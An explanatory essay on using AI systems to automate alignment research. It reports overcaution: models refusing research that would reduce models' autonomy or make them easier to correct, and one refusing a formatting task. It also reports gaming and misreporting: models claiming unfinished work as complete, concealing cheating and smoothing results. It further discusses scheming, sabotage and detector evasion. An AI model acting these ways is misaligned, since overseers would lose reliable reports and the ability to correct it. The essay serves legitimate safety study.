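In 2021 Yudkowsky argued that people could not check the most powerful things an AI might offer them. His example was an AI that designs microscopic machines and supplies the DNA sequences for the proteins that would build them. Nobody can read such a sequence and work out everything the machines will do. Someone suggested that people could check the AI's explanation of the design instead. Yudkowsky answered that a superintelligence could write convincing explanations of false claims, so people would need a reason to trust it before reading them.

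Christiano disagreed in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), calling this claim probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He wrote that in research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He also expected AI systems to propose ideas, find problems in them and suggest changes well before any system was catastrophically dangerous. People would then check work by systems much closer to their own level. But he conceded that companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it in time. He thought researchers would therefore have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of the most important questions.

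Much of ordinary science supports Christiano. A chemist may spend years looking for a catalyst that another laboratory can test in an afternoon. Wentworth nevertheless takes nearly the opposite view in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), which traces most of their disagreements about AI to this one. He expects that if he researched his keyboard, desk, refrigerator or water bottle in depth, it would usually turn out to be bad in some way that he had not noticed and would have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix such faults, because customers who don't notice them buy the product anyway. Wentworth expects alignment research delegated to an AI to have similar faults. He thinks delegating most of it has a real chance of succeeding, but he does not expect it to.

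Some readers of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* objected that Wentworth had attacked a different claim. Christiano had claimed that checking is easier than producing, not that checking is easy. One reader pointed out that they could tell a bottle was watertight without knowing how to make one. Finding the faults in a refrigerator is likewise easier than building a better one, even if it takes a week of research. The correction is fair, but bootstrapping also needs checking to be fast enough. If a safety method takes a century to invent and thirty years to check, checking is easier but still takes too long.

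Wentworth answered that customers can usually get the properties they know how to check, and that the problem is the properties they don't know how to check. For example, he has often noticed that his screen was badly placed only when his neck hurt hours later. He argues that one property is enough to rule out delegating to an AI system if people's survival depends on it and they cannot check it. His candidates include whether the system is strategically deceptive, whether it builds another AI, and whether its notions of "human" and "dead" extend to new situations as people's do. Another commenter replied that strategic deception takes many forms, some of which developers can detect. The commenter suggested that developers could use the detectable forms to learn how readily their training produces deception, and stop until they understood it better. That would help only if a company that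 found deception was willing to stop.

Defenders of the rule also appeal to computer science, where many researchers believe that some problems are far harder to solve than to check. Wentworth thinks this proves little, because those researchers are talking about NP, a class that by definition contains only problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Choosing the refrigerator that best fits one's long-term values is not in that class. A commenter added that more computing power would not help, because nobody can write down the test the computer should run.

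Christiano and Wentworth had already argued about how easily alignment work can be checked, in the comments on Leike's *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022). Christiano thought recognising a good answer is much easier than finding one in mathematics, physics and computer science, whereas some other fields rely on complicated judgements. He put alignment somewhere in the middle, with large differences between its branches. Wentworth thought checking was easy only in fields that had found exact formulations of the things they study, which alignment has not done.

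Another commenter offered cryptography as a warning. Cryptographers had spent perhaps ten times as much effort learning to recognise a good cipher as designing AES, a widely used one, and still could not prove it secure. Christiano answered that recognising a good attack is easier than inventing one. He is right about any particular attack, but a cipher is secure only if no practical attack exists, including those nobody has thought of. Checking a cipher therefore requires inventing attacks, which is the harder task. Checking a claim that a model will behave well in every situation likewise requires finding situations in which it might not.

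A further comment illustrated the worry with numbers. Suppose that 2²⁰⁰ possible documents would look like promising alignment proposals to a reviewer, and that 2¹⁰⁰ of them would work. A document drawn at random from the promising ones then has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of working, and the reviewer cannot improve those odds by looking for proposals that seem more promising. Christiano objected that the same argument would apply to proposals by people. Wentworth replied that people have some access to how they arrived at their own ideas, so they can trust the process as well as the result. Christiano also thought that fooling a reviewer is easier than doing good work if the review is short, but that good work soon becomes easier if the review is long and well-informed critics take part.

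Christiano seems right about work that comes with an accepted test, such as a proof of an agreed statement, and about most experiments that other laboratories can repeat. Wentworth's argument is stronger where reviewers don't know what to look for, or where a fault appears only after long use. Yudkowsky's argument applies best to plans from a system far more capable than its reviewers, if nobody can see a plan's effects until it is carried out.

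### Selecting with a test and training against it

An imperfect test can still be useful, depending on how people use it. Suppose a laboratory has a long list of training methods, of which only 10% produce an aligned model. It also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. The laboratory picks a method at random, trains a model and runs the test. If the model passes, the probability that it is aligned is

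$$P(\text{aligned} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9} = 0.5$$

Out of a thousand such models, 100 are aligned and 90 of those pass. The other 900 are misaligned, and 90 of those pass too. A model that passes is therefore five times as likely to be aligned as an untested one. If a model fails, the laboratory can discard it and try another method. On average, it will need to try between five and six models to get one that passes.

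The laboratory might instead make passing the test part of the training objective. Training changes a model's parameters in small steps, in whatever direction raises the score. If every misaligned model that fails is only a few steps away from a misaligned model that passes, training will tend to find the passing version, which no longer shows the symptom that the test detects. Almost every misaligned model will then pass. Out of a thousand models that pass, only about 100 will be aligned, so the probability that a passing model is aligned is back to 10%.

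A food inspector who finds clean taps on an unannounced visit has some evidence that the rest of the kitchen is clean. If the inspector announces that clean taps earn the top rating, restaurants will polish their taps whether or not the rest of the kitchen is clean. Training a model against an alignment test could still improve its alignment if becoming aligned were the easiest way to pass, but the laboratory could not tell from the test whether this had happened.

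Selection also has limits. If only 1% of methods work and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the probability of alignment to just 2%. The calculation also assumes that each method has its own independent chance of working. Perhaps alignment is instead either easy, so that every method works, or hard, so that none does. If the chance that it is easy is 10%, a model that passes at the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But if the first model fails and the second passes, the chance is

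$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.1} = 0.1$$

After two failures and then a pass, the figure is about 1%. A laboratory that tests models until one passes, without keeping track of how many failed, learns nothing from the test.

Real searches are usually somewhere between selection and training. The agents in Anthropic's August study saw each score before choosing their next method, so they could gradually learn what the benchmarks rewarded. The benchmark the researchers hid from them was closer to pure selection.

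### Experiments and arguments

Which tests exist depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith, in his 2025 essay on automating alignment research, divides work according to how people can evaluate it:

| Kind of work | How people evaluate it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | They see whether a measured quantity improved | Lowering a model's rate of reward hacking |
| Normal science | They use experiments, predictions and mathematics | Finding out whether training on insecure code causes broader misbehaviour |
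| Conceptual research | They think and argue about it | Deciding which dangers a safety plan has to cover |

Carlsmith thinks people have a good record in judging normal science, because new experiments keep testing their ideas. They have a much weaker record in philosophy, political debate and predictions about the distant future, where disagreements can last indefinitely. His categories depend on how people evaluate an idea, not on how hard it was to think of. Relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it counts as normal science because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions.

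He expects empirical alignment research to be roughly as hard to evaluate as physics or biology. In some ways it is easier, since researchers can run experiments at computer speed and inspect every part of a network. He worries more about conceptual alignment research. Researchers already disagree about which existing work is good, so it is unclear whose judgement an AI should learn to satisfy. He is cautiously optimistic that building an alignment MVP will not require major conceptual advances, but people will still have to combine the experimental results into an estimate of risk.

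Carlsmith also distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process behind it. Someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can study its claims, or ask who wrote it and who reviewed it. Most judgements combine the two. A detective may believe a detailed and consistent alibi partly because an ordinary suspect could not have invented it. The same alibi would be weak evidence from a superintelligence, which could have invented it. People who review a colleague's research usually have good reason to think the colleague was trying to get it right, but they may not have good reason to think this of an AI.

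Records of how research was done can make audits of it much more accurate. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) describes audits of work by two automated research systems, where some of the work contained hidden flaws in method. Audits based on the manuscript alone were 53.7% accurate on a balanced set of cases, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy rose to 81.5% when the audits included records of how the systems had done the work.

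Another way to evaluate the process is to study how a model generalises. If people can check physics problems at the first two levels of difficulty but not at the third, they can train a model on the first level and see how well it does on the second. Good results are some evidence that it will also do well on the third. A scheming model could undermine this evidence by behaving well wherever it knows people can check. Carlsmith therefore wants tools for reading a model's reasoning and internal workings, which might show whether it is trying to answer honestly, even when nobody can judge the answer itself.

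Carlsmith suggests other ways to test these methods besides planting errors. Researchers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields reach the same results with the model's help. For conceptual work, they could use narrow philosophical questions on which experts largely agree, or build a simulated society and test predictions about what will happen in it.

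Carlsmith is also somewhat reassured that other industries need to solve similar problems. Companies want AI to design products and cure diseases, and capabilities researchers have to deal with models that flatter them or cheat on tests. But mistakes in these fields are usually easier to recover from than a mistake in a safety argument, and companies may automate capabilities research well before they learn to evaluate fuzzier work.

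### Errors that survive review

Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, explain how automated alignment research could mislead people even if no AI is trying to sabotage it. They suppose that all the research on a new model ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the model is to be scheming. If the researchers find no way to make the model safe, they at least know they have failed. A persuasive but wrong assessment is worse, because the developers will then confidently deploy a dangerous model.

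They expect such mistakes because alignment research contains many fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. Since nobody can safely give a model a real opportunity to cause serious harm, researchers have to infer what it would do from honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and signals inside the network, and each inference takes judgement. Even a routine search for bad behaviour requires researchers to decide what to look for, how realistic to make the situation and how to interpret an ambiguous reply.

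A fuzzy task can still be easy to supervise. People cannot define exactly what makes something a picture of a bus, but they rarely fail to recognise one. Scientific judgement is less reliable. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. They were able to correct the mistake because they could test their ideas. Psychologists find theirs harder to test and have been slower to correct mistakes.

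Human researchers make undetected errors too. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites controlled trials in which peer reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors that experimenters had inserted into a manuscript, and training the reviewers helped little. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to think that errors in AI research will be even harder to find:

- Training on human approval favours work that looks right to people, so the errors that remain will tend to be those that people miss.
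- AI systems make unfamiliar mistakes. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested, which a human researcher would be unlikely to do.
- Copies of one model share parameters and training data, so many pieces of research may contain the same mistake.
- Agents can produce far more research than people can, which puts reviewers under pressure to read quickly and makes it harder to see how the results depend on one another.
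- A solution for superintelligence may rest on concepts or arguments that people cannot follow at all.

Some of these reasons are still predictions. Nobody seems to have measured whether experts miss more errors in alignment papers by AI than in comparable papers by people. There is better evidence that current models produce misleading work. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. The testers could recognise these failures because they knew the tasks were impossible, but researchers often don't know whether a task has a solution.

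The errors would matter less if later work exposed them in time. In most sciences, someone eventually builds on a false result, finds that it does not hold, and corrects it. But the first clear sign of an error in a safety assessment might be a deployed model behaving harmfully. Errors could also spread before then. If agents start to design the measures that other agents try to improve, a flaw in one measure will affect all the research that relies on it.

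Christiano's 2022 reply to Yudkowsky partly answers this argument. He agreed that people must get alignment right at the first critical attempt, but thought they could learn beforehand by studying failures in small models and testing their tools on them. Bowkis and colleagues agree that such tests are possible on models below human level, where misbehaviour is often easy to catch. They doubt that the methods that pass will keep working on stronger models, and an experiment on a weak model cannot show whether they will.

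### Ten papers and one assumption

An assessment can also be wrong even when every paper behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine agents producing ten papers that each give some evidence that the next model is not scheming. All ten might rely on the same theory of how models behave, for instance that training selects one of the characters a model has learned to imitate. If that theory is wrong, all ten may be worthless.

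Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose people start with even odds that the model is scheming, and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the odds after ten of them are

$$1 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \frac{1}{1024}$$

This is a probability of 1 in 1,025, or about 0.1%. Now suppose that after reading the papers, people still see a 10% chance that the shared theory is false and that the papers therefore show nothing. In that case the probability of scheming is still 50%. The overall probability is

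$$0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times \frac{1}{1025} \approx 0.051$$

The risk is about 5%, roughly fifty times the risk for independent papers. Almost all of the risk comes from the chance that the theory is false, so a hundred more papers based on the same theory would leave it at about 5%. To cut the risk to 1%, people would have to reduce their doubt about the theory from 10% to just under 2%. One good test of the theory could therefore reduce the risk more than any number of papers that assume it.

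In practice, reviewers have no list of the assumptions that papers share. They can easily spot two papers that use the same technique, but the agents' training, the reviewers' own biases and the habits of the field can all connect papers in ways that are harder to see. Connections can also appear suddenly. If a new model learns to influence its own training, every paper based on the assumption that it couldn't do so fails at once. People could ask an agent to pick a few decisive papers, which would leave fewer connections to trace, but they would then have to trust the agent's choice.

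More AI reviewers may not solve the problem, because reviewers can share errors too. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine AI judges that so often made the same errors that it was worth only about two independent votes. A standard formula shows why enlarging such a panel achieves little. If the errors of any two judges have correlation *ρ*, then *n* judges are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

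independent ones. Nine judges are worth two when *ρ* is about 0.44, and at that correlation even a thousand would be worth only about 2.3.

Reviews of published science show a similar pattern. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared AI and human reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals, with the help of 45 scientists. Pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21.0% of the points they raised, compared with 3.1% for pairs of human reviewers. But about a quarter of the AI reviewers' points were unlike any that a human reviewer raised, so a panel with both kinds of reviewer should cover more than a panel with only one.

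### Helping people judge

Scalable oversight might improve such judgements. Developers could divide a difficult question into easier ones, as in ALBA, have AIs argue before a judge, or write down standards for an AI to apply. Carlsmith doubts that these methods will always be enough. A large team of people without relevant training would probably struggle to judge new work in string theory, even if AIs divided up the task and debated each part. But he points out that an alignment MVP requires people to judge research only at the level of the best human experts.

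The simplest way AI can help is by reviewing work for mistakes. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several leading models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together they found 93, so their misses overlapped only partly. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted something from a paper. This is worrying for safety assessments, where a missing test can matter more than a mistake in the tests that researchers ran. Litvak also did not count false alarms, so a system could have scored well by flagging many things that were not errors.

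#### Debate

Debate is the most studied of the more ambitious methods. Two equally capable AIs defend opposing answers, and a person or a weaker AI decides who is right. Each debater has a reason to point out the weakest step in the other's case, so the judge may need to check only that step. In earlier experiments, debate helped when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not, but it did not consistently help when everyone had the same information.

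Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested human judges on ten scientific and technological subjects that few of them knew much about. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one, each in three turns of at most 100 words. About half the judges started with a mistaken general belief about the subject. The judges chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterward. When a single AI argued for one answer, which was sometimes the false one, accuracy stayed close to 50%.

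Debate corrected some mistaken beliefs, although judges could have got half the answers right by guessing. A weighted vote among several judges did best, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. The benefit may also not extend beyond the statements debated. When Carro and colleagues asked about a related statement that the debaters had not discussed, accuracy rose only from 50.6% to 58.4%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

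AI judges gained less. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, though the fall was not statistically significant. In panels of similar AI judges, those that started in the minority abandoned a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one. More varied panels showed the opposite pattern.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation for the mixed results. In its version of debate, one model answers a programming or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model judges the answer. In three of five combinations of models, debate helped the judge more than hearing only the first model defend itself, mostly by making the judge reject more wrong answers. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers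 from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A single critique without any rebuttals gave almost all the benefit. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, and the experiments covered only problems whose answers a computer can check.

A method that helps a judge decide may still fail when developers use the judge's decisions for training, as the selection example suggests. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that accuracy eventually collapsed under ordinary RLAIF, which is reinforcement learning with scores supplied by an AI. When models trained by debating each other, accuracy reached a higher peak and stayed there for many more steps. That stability is valuable because, as in the weak-to-strong experiments, developers without correct answers cannot tell when to stop training.

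The researchers had correct answers available, and they call the lack of evidence from fields that lack such answers the most important open question. Accuracy also levelled off below what training on correct answers could achieve. Carro and colleagues cite another 2026 study in which debate training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

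#### Scarce expert feedback

Sometimes experts can judge the work but have time to review only a little of it. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, studied this problem using plans for alignment experiments. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 about 300 research proposals and trained it to write a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment on each. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, stood in for the expert and wrote detailed reviews with scores. Another copy of Haiku supplied most of the scores during training.

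Training against Haiku's scores alone raised the expert's scores at first, but they began to fall after a few hundred steps. At its best, this training achieved 39% of the improvement that Haiku could make when the expert scored everything. Ye and Benton then collected new expert reviews at intervals and trained the scoring model to reproduce them, so that it kept up with the plans that Haiku was learning to write. This achieved the whole improvement with a tenth as many expert reviews. In a parallel experiment on short stories, a scoring model that learned only from the expert's numerical scores was much easier to exploit than one that also learned from the expert's written reasons.

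The saving is large, but full expert scoring used up to around 100,000 samples, so a tenth of that is still around 10,000. At an hour per review, these would take a human expert about five years of full-time work. Ye and Benton also measured success by Opus's assessment of the plans, without running the experiments. The method can apply an expert's judgement to far more work than the expert could read, but it will also reproduce the expert's mistakes.

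#### Putting the parts back together

Bowkis and colleagues think existing methods may stall on safety assessments, partly because dividing a fuzzy task can leave parts that are also fuzzy. For example, someone may still have to decide how much an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model reveals about a much larger one, and experts may disagree. Dividing the task helps only if each part is easier to judge than the whole, which researchers have not yet shown for this kind of work.

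The other difficulty is recombining the parts. In a typical debate, the parts form a chain of deduction, so one false step refutes the argument. But the parts of a safety assessment are probabilities, and many of them depend on the same assumptions. A judge could evaluate each of the ten papers perfectly and still combine the results into a risk estimate of 0.1% instead of the correct 5%. Bowkis and colleagues know of no method that handles this satisfactorily.

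One proposal is to test new methods on tasks that experts find easy to judge and other people find hard, so that the experts can supply the right answers. Another is to have one team prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while a second team, with AI help, tries to find them. To reduce the amount of evidence that people have to combine, agents could periodically condense a large body of research into a few new studies. Another agent would read only those studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original research, and the studies would be scored on how well it did. People could then check a few studies carefully instead of skimming thousands. But the score measures agreement with the original research, so if a false assumption runs through all of it, the condensed studies can repeat the error and still score well.

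## Repeating the step with each stronger model

A false assumption that survives one safety assessment can spoil the next one too, because bootstrapping uses each approved model to help assess its successor. In the plan Bowkis and colleagues describe, many copies of agent N work with human researchers to develop methods for aligning a more capable agent N+1 and to produce its overall safety assessment. If the assessment shows a low enough risk, the developers deploy N+1, which then helps to assess N+2. At first, agents run experiments and people judge what the results mean. Later, agents invent the measures and write most of the assessments, while people act more like a funding body reviewing the results of its grants.

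Agent 0, the first in the chain, must not be scheming (pursuing a hidden objective), and there is no earlier agent to provide evidence that it isn't. It can have other faults, such as occasional reward hacking.

At each step, the capability gap between agents N and N+1 must also be small enough that N and its human colleagues can do the research that N+1 requires. If N+1 is going to work on alignment, it must be safe, and people must also be able to judge its research well enough to assess N+2 reliably. If nobody could evaluate that research, the process would stop even if N+1 were harmless.

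### Five assessments in a row

Suppose the chain has five links, and that at each one there is a 95% probability that the agent people approve really is safe. If the errors are independent, the probability that all five assessments are right is

$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77$$

If five assessments are each right 95% of the time, independently of one another, there is a 23% chance that at least one unsafe agent gets through. To keep the total risk at 5%, each assessment would have to be right about 99% of the time. Smaller steps make each assessment easier but require more assessments. Ten assessments that are each right 97.5% of the time have a 78% chance of all being right, about the same as five at 95%, so doubling the number of steps helps only if it more than halves the risk at each one.

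Correlation between the errors raises the 77%, which may seem surprising after the example of the ten papers. Those papers all supported one conclusion, so independent evidence made it much safer. Here every assessment has to be right, and it is better for the errors to fall together than to be spread over many possible chains. If all five assessments are always right or wrong together, the figure is 95%. For a case in between, suppose there is a 4% chance that all five rely on the same false theory and are wrong. Each can still be right 95% of the time overall if it is right about 99% of the time when the theory is true. All five are then right with probability

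$$0.96 \times \left(\frac{0.95}{0.96}\right)^5 \approx 0.91$$

Error correction also raises the figure, if people discover a wrong assessment before the unsafe agent does serious harm. But a check that relies on the same false theory will miss the shared error. The table gives the probability that no error gets through uncorrected, assuming people never catch the shared one:

| Share of separate errors caught in time | All errors independent | 4% chance of a shared error |
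|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 91% |
| Half | 88% | 94% |
| Nine in ten | 98% | 96% |

Better checking can bring the figure arbitrarily close to 100% if errors are independent, but the shared error limits it to 96%. Correlation therefore harms a laboratory most when its checks are otherwise good.

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to measure the real ones. The 95% is unlikely to stay constant, since later agents may be harder to assess. Errors also become harder to catch in time, because an unsafe agent that has joined the research can influence the checks that would expose it.

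### How a link can fail

A link can fail in several ways, and they call for different remedies:

- **The agent works against the task.** A scheming agent N could sabotage the research on N+1 or withhold its best ideas.
- **The agent does not try hard.** It does careless work and presents it as finished.
- **The agent tries but is not good enough.** It makes honest mistakes that neither it nor its reviewers notice.
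- **The agent finds no solution and reports this.** Its developers still lack a way to align N+1, but they know it.

Developers have a clear reason to stop only when they get an honest report of failure. A commenter on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* suggested that honest incompetence could be more dangerous than poor effort. People notice poor effort on everyday tasks, so developers may fix it and then trust an agent that still can't solve the hard problems. A more capable agent might solve them, but it would also be harder to assess.

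Carlsmith maps failures along the whole route. He first asks whether developers ever got an alignment MVP, which for him must match the top human experts at alignment research:

| Did they get an alignment MVP? | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Yes | No amount of research at that level was enough, even with the stronger systems it helped to build |
| Yes | Enough research would have worked, but they lacked the time, or did not invest the computing power, staff or money |
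| No | Their AIs were not capable of the research |
| No | Their AIs were capable but schemed, and sabotaged or withheld it |
| No | The field had too few examples of good work and too few experts to train capable AIs to do it |
| No | They did not put in the practical effort, such as building suitable tools and training tasks |
| No | They could not evaluate the research, so the AIs cheated, flattered them or left them with no idea what to think |

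Carlsmith is least concerned about a lack of capability. He expects that any AI able to escape human control could also do expert-level alignment research, and would eventually need to do it for its own purposes. He takes the shortages of time, data and effort very seriously, but he has no clever answer to them and thinks developers just have to do the work and make the time.

If capable AIs would scheme by default, he sees three options. Developers could use systems without long-term goals for some of the research, or learn to detect and prevent scheming. They could also use AIs that may be scheming, while closing off their opportunities to do harm and checking everything they produce. He considers this third option very dangerous and at best temporary. It suits experiments better than conceptual work, because reviewers would have to judge the research without trusting the AI that produced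 it.

### Handing over the research

Joshua Clymer argues that human safety researchers should aim to safely replace themselves with AI and leave their replacements to align superintelligence. *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (Clymer, 2025) defines a company as having passed the buck once AI agents do most of its AI research and human oversight no longer makes much difference to safety. This could happen while people still formally approve every decision, because a researcher responsible for agents that finish 10,000 four-hour tasks a day cannot follow what the agents are doing.

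Clymer compares the agents with the people they would replace, who can also make mistakes, leak secrets or collude with a misaligned AI. On this standard, handing over improves safety if the agents are more capable than those people at everything relevant to the task, and more trustworthy. Capability is the easier condition to test. A company could remove a year of safety research from an agent's training data and see whether the agent rediscovers the results. For trust, Clymer offers four arguments that a company could combine:

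- the agents are roughly aligned and will stay that way until they finish the task;
- automated controls, with agents monitoring one another, would stop them from doing harm even if they were misaligned;
- agents have already done so much research under human supervision that more of it would be unlikely to change the decision;
- the agents have incentives to behave safely, such as rewards for reporting one another.

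The first argument has to hold for a long chain of successors. Clymer compares alignment to a ball in a bowl. A small change in the agents' work nudges the ball, and it rolls back to the centre as the agents find and repair whatever the change has broken. A large change could knock it out of the bowl. If the comparison is accurate, errors need not accumulate from one successor to the next, unlike in the calculation above. But Clymer does not know whether it is accurate, and the correction it describes depends on the agents going wrong in different ways. If all the agents find the same bad idea persuasive, none of them will correct the others.

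Yudkowsky asked in the comments how people who cannot tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could train an AI to report good ones. Clymer gave the example of an AI that faithfully imitates Yudkowsky working for three months. Copies of it would create and check an imitation that can work for six months, and so on up to decades. People would not need to judge the AI's final opinions if they could confirm that it changes its mind in response to evidence as a reasonable person would. Yudkowsky doubted that an AI could imitate him at all without becoming dangerous. Clymer accepted that it might be dangerous by default and said preventing this was the main problem left for people to solve.

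Clymer also conceded that the people at the start of the process could not control the agents at the end. They would have to trust those agents to act as intended, even though the agents could do something else entirely.

Another commenter asked what a company should do when it catches an agent planning to betray it. Training the agent against the detector might only teach it to hide its plans better. Clymer proposed using a second detector to check whether the training had worked, and repeating the process until the company found detectors that agents could not easily fool. The commenter replied that, as with any test that developers also use for training, the company would mostly be unable to tell whether the agent had improved or the detectors had stopped working. Clymer agreed that such work requires constant suspicion.

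Another objection was that many three-month workers cannot always replace one person working for six months, because some problems need a long sequence of steps, each depending on the last. The notes workers pass to each other also leave things out. Clymer answered that the scheme was only an illustration and that agents would probably find better ones.

Clymer's comparison with human researchers is useful because it gives a company something definite to test. But agents can be safer than the people they replace and still be unsafe, as they would be if neither group could align the next model.

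### Looking for sabotage

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence on whether models work against safety research. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 by having each act as a research assistant inside a leading AI company. Another AI played the user and supplied the results of the assistant's actions, using a more realistic version of the auditing tool Petri.

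The tasks gave the assistant a possible reason to cheat. For example, it might have to write training data to make a model less inclined to preserve itself, and in some versions that model was the assistant. An AI judge flagged a small share of the attempts as sabotage. People reviewed a sample of these and found only false alarms, usually cases where the assistant had a reasonable explanation for a poor choice.

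However, the early Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help. They objected to research that would reduce models' autonomy, or argued that an AI should not take part in its own training without proper human approval. They refused much less often when the goal was ordinary, such as improving a model's mathematics. When working alone, they often reported a task as complete without attempting it. Sonnet 4.5 even refused to help format descriptions of the study's test scenarios.

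An open refusal is much safer than sabotage, and insisting on human approval is arguably good behaviour. But bootstrapping requires models to help change other models' values and make those models easier to correct, and these two models declined that kind of research most often.

Souly and colleagues acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident of not being caught. When asked, the models also identified the sabotage scenarios as tests with high accuracy, often because the stakes were so high, although they could barely distinguish the simulation from real use on ordinary coding tasks. Without prompting, the early Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 17.1% of cases when it reasoned before acting, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3%. The researchers could not read GPT-5's reasoning. The study is therefore decent evidence that these four models do not readily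 sabotage research, but weak evidence about how a model that waits for a safe opportunity would behave.

### Work that looks finished

Poor effort is much better documented. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt described giving Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 long, difficult projects over a period of months. The models often stopped early, claimed to have finished and played down the problems. One, asked to reproduce a published experiment, skipped substantial parts without mentioning it. Another set up new computers with a script that printed errors, then reported that the job was done.

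In another case, Greenblatt had a model combine the methods that several agents, working separately, had used to try to raise a score. One of the methods was open cheating. The model did not point this out, but acknowledged it immediately when asked. Models usually answered direct questions honestly, which suggests that they often had the relevant information but did not volunteer it.

Greenblatt tried to enforce thoroughness by letting an agent stop only after it printed a promise that it had completed the whole task, but agents sometimes printed this when it was false. Separate AI reviewers helped, but agents' flattering reports often misled them, and runs in which agents cheated could look better than honest ones. Measures designed for particular faults removed about 80% of one problem and 50% of another.

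Greenblatt does not think the models were deliberately sabotaging the work. The likely cause is training on tasks that are hard to grade, where looking successful can earn as much reward as succeeding. If so, the fault should be worst in the research alignment most needs. Greenblatt gives a 70% chance that the fault will be much less common within a year on tasks like these, but thinks it will very likely persist on conceptual questions where even experts disagree.

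These are mainly one person's impressions, from unusually demanding use, and Greenblatt admits that it is often hard to tell a lack of honesty from a lack of ability. But others had similar experiences. One reply quotes Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist who used Claude to write a paper. Claude was supposed to plot a band showing the uncertainty in a calculation, but it dropped one source of uncertainty that seemed too large, then smoothed the curve to make it look better. Another commenter said that people in large organisations also exaggerate their work and hide mistakes, and that these habits may be easier to correct in an AI.

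The models are now old. Anthropic said that Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, had improved on many of these behaviours, although it often tried to cheat on impossible programming tasks.

The most substantial disagreement came from an AI company employee, who accepted most of the observations but argued that current models do not scheme, persistently seek power or plan ways to hide their mistakes, although many people had thought models this capable might. In the employee's view, this makes it more likely that useful automated researchers will arrive before models with those faults. The employee still did not think current AIs were aligned enough to automate alignment research.

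Greenblatt mostly agreed but changed his estimates less. In 2024 he had put the chance of scheming at about 4% for a model significantly more capable than Mythos Preview, a strong Anthropic model of the time, if developers trained it in basically the same way. Because he already expected little scheming at this level, he learned little from not seeing any. He attributed perhaps a third of the total risk to schemers that appear before AI makes human researchers obsolete, and the rest to what happens later in the chain.

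### Whether to rely on the plan

Some critics reject bootstrapping without predicting which step will fail. They argue that a company that expects AI to solve alignment is admitting that it doesn't expect to solve the problem itself. In their view, the company doesn't know how hard the problem is and plans to use an untried method, even though failure could be catastrophic. One critic compares this to planning a moon landing before the invention of metalworking, and calling it good progress to build the wooden rockets from oak instead of maple.

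A company could answer that its rivals would build superintelligence anyway, with worse methods. The critic finds this more understandable but still wrong. He or she thinks a company that believes this should call its plan unacceptably dangerous and campaign for a global halt. Presenting the plan as adequate makes other people less worried, which makes it harder for everyone to agree to slow down. Pachocki's warning about scaling at maximum speed partly admits the danger.

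The case for the plan starts from the shortage of human researchers. Carlsmith thinks aligning superintelligence could take an enormous amount of work, perhaps in very little time. If AI speeds up capabilities research while safety research still depends on a few slow humans, they will probably run out of time. He also argues that an alignment MVP is no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence would itself count as one. So if people could build an aligned superintelligence unaided, they could also build an alignment MVP and then have its help with the rest.

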